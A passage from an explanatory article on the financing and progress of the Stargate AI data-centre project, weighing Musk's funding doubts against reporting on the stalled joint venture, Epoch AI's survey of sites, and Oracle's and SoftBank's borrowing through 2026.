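Bloomberg's comparison with Foxconn, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, raised a separate doubt, based on Trump's record of promoting investments. In 2017 Foxconn promised to spend $10 billion on a factory campus in Wisconsin and to employ 13,000 people there. By 2021 it had cut the plan to $672 million and 1,454 jobs. That is a good reason to distrust investment figures announced at the White House, but a poor guide to whether SoftBank could pay. Foxconn shrank its factory because its business plans changed,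 not because it had run out of money.

The doubt about the word "intends" came from the partners' own announcement, which was public before Musk posted. In the same article, thezvi was less skeptical than Musk, writing that the companies "collectively" had the money or could get it, but he was counting Microsoft and Nvidia, which were not equity funders.

The two unnamed insiders cited by the Financial Times had the most direct knowledge of the financing. They spoke after Musk's posts, which may have prompted reporters to seek them out. Their remarks then spread much as Musk's had. Mario Nawfal, who has a large following on X, quoted one of them in a post that called Stargate "already falling apart before it even starts", which went well beyond what the two had told the newspaper.

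Musk made the doubt about the $500 billion famous but gave no evidence for it. The evidence came from the announcement's wording, the Financial Times's sources and, three weeks later, Goto's admission that the figure "is a plan".

Musk's posts did not put investors off. Shares in AI-linked companies kept rising, and Arm's were well above their December level by 11 February. The sharp fall in those weeks, on 27 January, followed the release of DeepSeek's model. But share prices are weak evidence about Stargate's funding, because shareholders in a chip company could expect to gain even if the partners spent only a fraction of the $500 billion.

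### The venture stalls

In mid-2025 Oracle said that Stargate was "not formed yet", about five months after the partners had promised to begin deploying $100 billion "immediately". In July the Wall Street Journal reported that the venture had scaled back its plans. PYMNTS's *Stargate Dials Back Near-Term Goal Amid Disagreement Over Data Center Sites* reported that the company had made no deals to build a data centre in its first six months. The new goal was one small data centre by the end of the year, probably in Ohio.

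Musk repeated his January claim on X that month, writing "They simply don't." The Journal's report gave him better support than he had in January, because a company that has signed no deals cannot have spent $100 billion. However, the report described a disagreement between the partners about sites, which does not establish that SoftBank was short of money.

In the same week, OpenAI announced a deal with Oracle for 4.5 gigawatts of new capacity and called it part of Stargate. With Abilene, the two companies would have more than 5 gigawatts under development. The technology writer M.G. Siegler said that Stargate "still only exists in name", then added an update when OpenAI presented the Oracle deal as an expansion of the project.

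In September 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced five more sites, in Texas, New Mexico, Ohio and the Midwest, and said that Stargate now had more than $400 billion of planned investment over three years. They expected to secure the full $500 billion and 10 gigawatts by the end of 2025, ahead of schedule.

They missed that target, according to a February 2026 report by The Information, which cited three people involved in what it called a "shelved idea". The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes* says that, according to the report, the joint venture had hired no staff and was not developing any data centres. The partners had argued over who was responsible for what and how to structure the collaboration. OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle declined to comment.

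The report also says that OpenAI tried to finance and build its own data centres, but lenders would not back projects costing billions of dollars for a company with heavy losses and an unproven business model. Bloomberg had raised the same worry about lenders in early 2025. OpenAI then went back to Oracle and SoftBank, made a separate deal with each, and bought capacity from Amazon, Google and others. The report's sources are anonymous, but its account is stronger evidence about the financing than anything Musk offered. It concerns OpenAI's credit, whereas Musk had questioned SoftBank's cash.

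### The name moves to other companies' sites

Two months later, the research group Epoch AI published *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey that seems to contradict The Information. The survey used satellite images, company announcements and regulatory filings, and found seven Stargate sites in the United States, all under active development, and more than 9 gigawatts of planned capacity.

| Site | Developer | Owner of the computer hardware | Planned gigawatts |
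|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | Oracle | 1.2 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Oracle | 2.0 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK Infrastructure | Oracle | 2.2 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Oracle | 1.3 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Oracle | 1.4 |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy (SoftBank) | SoftBank | 1.2 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank and Foxconn | SoftBank | under 0.3 |

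Both reports can be true. The Information wrote about the Stargate venture, the partners' jointly owned company, while Epoch counted data centres that carry the Stargate label. OpenAI now applies that label to sites built for it under separate contracts. The venture does not appear in the table. SoftBank, which took "financial responsibility" for the original project, owns the hardware at sites with about 1.5 gigawatts, roughly a sixth of the total, and Oracle owns it at the rest.

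Only Abilene was running in April 2026, with 0.6 gigawatts. Epoch AI's copy of the survey on Substack puts it at 0.3, but both versions estimate that four of the site's eight buildings were operating, which would be half of its 1.2 gigawatts. The higher figure is therefore more likely to be right.

Epoch concluded that the $500 billion project was "more than pure ambition" and that there was still time to finish by 2029. It also warned that plans can change after construction starts, and two already had:

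- OpenAI dropped a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts. Its executive Sachin Katti wrote that it "chose to put that additional capacity in other locations", according to TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center*. Microsoft has since partnered with Crusoe on the adjacent 900-megawatt site.
- At Lordstown, Epoch saw some cleared land but no large data centre under construction. Baxtel, a data-centre directory, now expects SoftBank's former car factory there to make data-centre equipment, because the city banned new data centres in 2025.

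Local opposition may also slow other sites. Many winners in the November 2026 midterm elections have promised to restrain data-centre construction, some through moratoriums.

### Oracle's financing

Oracle had the smaller role in the original plan, with a reported contribution of about $7 billion, but it now carries most of the financing. Its contract with OpenAI is worth $300 billion over five years, according to *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts* (Scott, 2026).

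On 20 November 2026 Oracle said that it had "secured all the funding we need" to fulfil the contract and that any media reports to the contrary were "incorrect and wrong". Musk had also used the word "secured" about SoftBank. Dina (2026) notes in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* that Oracle posted the statement a minute after US markets closed and did not say which reports it meant.

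Oracle had some grounds for the statement. Earlier that month it raised about $9.9 billion by selling shares and about $10.0 billion by selling bonds, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026). The bonds pay between 7% and 8.65% interest, so investors wanted a high return for the risk. Oracle had told investors in October that, apart from refinancing old debt, this $20 billion was all it would seek from capital markets for its building programme through fiscal 2030.

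Twenty billion dollars is a small part of what the data centres cost. Oracle also expects to reduce the cash it needs up front by having suppliers finance some of the equipment and customers bring their own hardware or pay in advance. Oracle says in its statement that the supplier financing is in place, but does not give the amount or terms.

Oracle does not expect its free cash flow to turn positive until the second half of fiscal 2028. From fiscal 2029 it hopes to pay for further growth itself, with more than $30 billion of free cash flow that year. "Fully funded" therefore means that Oracle believes it can keep building until then. OpenAI may still be unable to pay its bills, which is the risk that had worried lenders.

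### SoftBank's borrowing

SoftBank has raised far more than $10 billion since January 2025, but most of the money it raised for OpenAI has gone into OpenAI's shares. By the end of September 2026 it had invested $54.6 billion in the company, and its cumulative investment is $64.6 billion, according to the Chinese business outlet Guandian New Media (观点新媒体, 2026). The $10 billion difference fits the plan Bloomberg described in September, under which SoftBank's investment would reach nearly $65 billion by October.

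SoftBank borrowed heavily to do this. Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026), the Bloomberg story, lists several of the loans:

- a $40 billion unsecured loan from earlier in 2026, of which SoftBank still owed $25.9 billion and planned to repay that balance in September;
- a $10 billion margin loan secured on its OpenAI shares;
- a two-year loan of $11.87 billion from around 20 banks, which had originally been meant to raise $10 billion.

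SoftBank was also considering a sale of $10 billion to $20 billion of junk bonds, which are issued by borrowers that rating agencies consider riskier. Some of the new borrowing replaces old loans, so the amounts do not add up to its total debt for OpenAI.

SoftBank's investment in OpenAI does not pay for a data centre directly. OpenAI may spend some of the money on computing, paying Oracle or another supplier for the service. Adding SoftBank's investment to Oracle's spending on buildings and chips therefore risks counting the same dollars twice.

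SoftBank's own data-centre work runs mainly through SB Energy, its American energy business. SoftBank and OpenAI together invested $1 billion in SB Energy in January 2026, and funds run by the investment firm Ares had provided $800 million the year before, according to Energy Connects' *OpenAI, SoftBank Invest $1 Billion in Stargate Partner SB Energy*. SB Energy is building the Milam County site, which had no computing capacity online in July. Epoch AI expects the site to cost $32.5 billion, so even if all $1.8 billion went to Milam, it would cover about 6% of the cost.

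Changing its plans for buying power equipment for American data centres cost SoftBank $3.7 billion between April and September 2026. Gulf Times' *Tech investor SoftBank Group logs $7bn quarterly net loss* (2026), an AFP story, gives this as one of several reasons for the quarterly loss.

SB Energy's largest project is newer than Epoch's survey. In August 2026 OpenAI signed a 20-year lease for a campus in Pike County, Ohio, on the site of a former uranium plant. OpenAI (2026) expects about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity there. SB Energy will build and own the campus, including a $33 billion power plant.

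Nvidia has agreed to bear part of the risk. If OpenAI abandons the lease and no other tenant appears, SB Energy may have to sell the campus for less than its value. Nvidia would then reportedly pay the difference, up to $105 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). In February 2025, analysts had asked Goto whether OpenAI would give lenders such a guarantee. Lenders can now rely partly on Nvidia, which has much stronger finances than OpenAI and will sell the chips for the site.

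### Spent, committed and announced

The clearest figure for money already spent is for Abilene. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, updated on 1 November 2026, estimates the site's capital cost at $31.2 billion, including the chips. The site now has about as much computing power as Epoch projected in April for the finished campus, which Oracle describes as "nearly complete". The cost is about 6% of $500 billion, and less than a third of the first $100 billion. Total spending is higher because construction is under way elsewhere, but the companies do not report the Stargate sites' costs separately.

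OpenAI's $300 billion contract with Oracle commits it to buy computing over five years. Not all of that is capital expenditure, because the payments must cover Oracle's electricity, staff and profit as well as its buildings and chips. The Ohio lease is a looser commitment. OpenAI will pay only as finished capacity becomes available, and will use "revenue, cash flow and capital raised", according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI, Nvidia, SB Energy finalize Ohio AI infrastructure deal*. Some of that capital may come from investors who have not yet agreed to provide it. Nvidia's $105 billion is the most it could have to pay under a guarantee, and it will pay nothing if the campus keeps a tenant.

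The rest of the $500 billion is still only announced, and the seven sites in Epoch's survey may not add up to that much. Epoch's estimates for Abilene and Milam come to about $26 billion to $27 billion per gigawatt of total power. At that rate, all seven sites would cost roughly $250 billion. The partners' figures imply a higher price of $50 billion per gigawatt, which would put the cost at about $480 billion if they meant total power, or about $335 billion if they meant only the power that reaches the computers, which is about 70% of total power.

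The Ohio campus could take the total past $500 billion. At Abilene's cost per gigawatt of computing power, 8 gigawatts would cost about $300 billion. But only the first 800 megawatts are due in 2028, and OpenAI expects construction to continue until 2032, three years past the four-year period the partners gave in January 2025.
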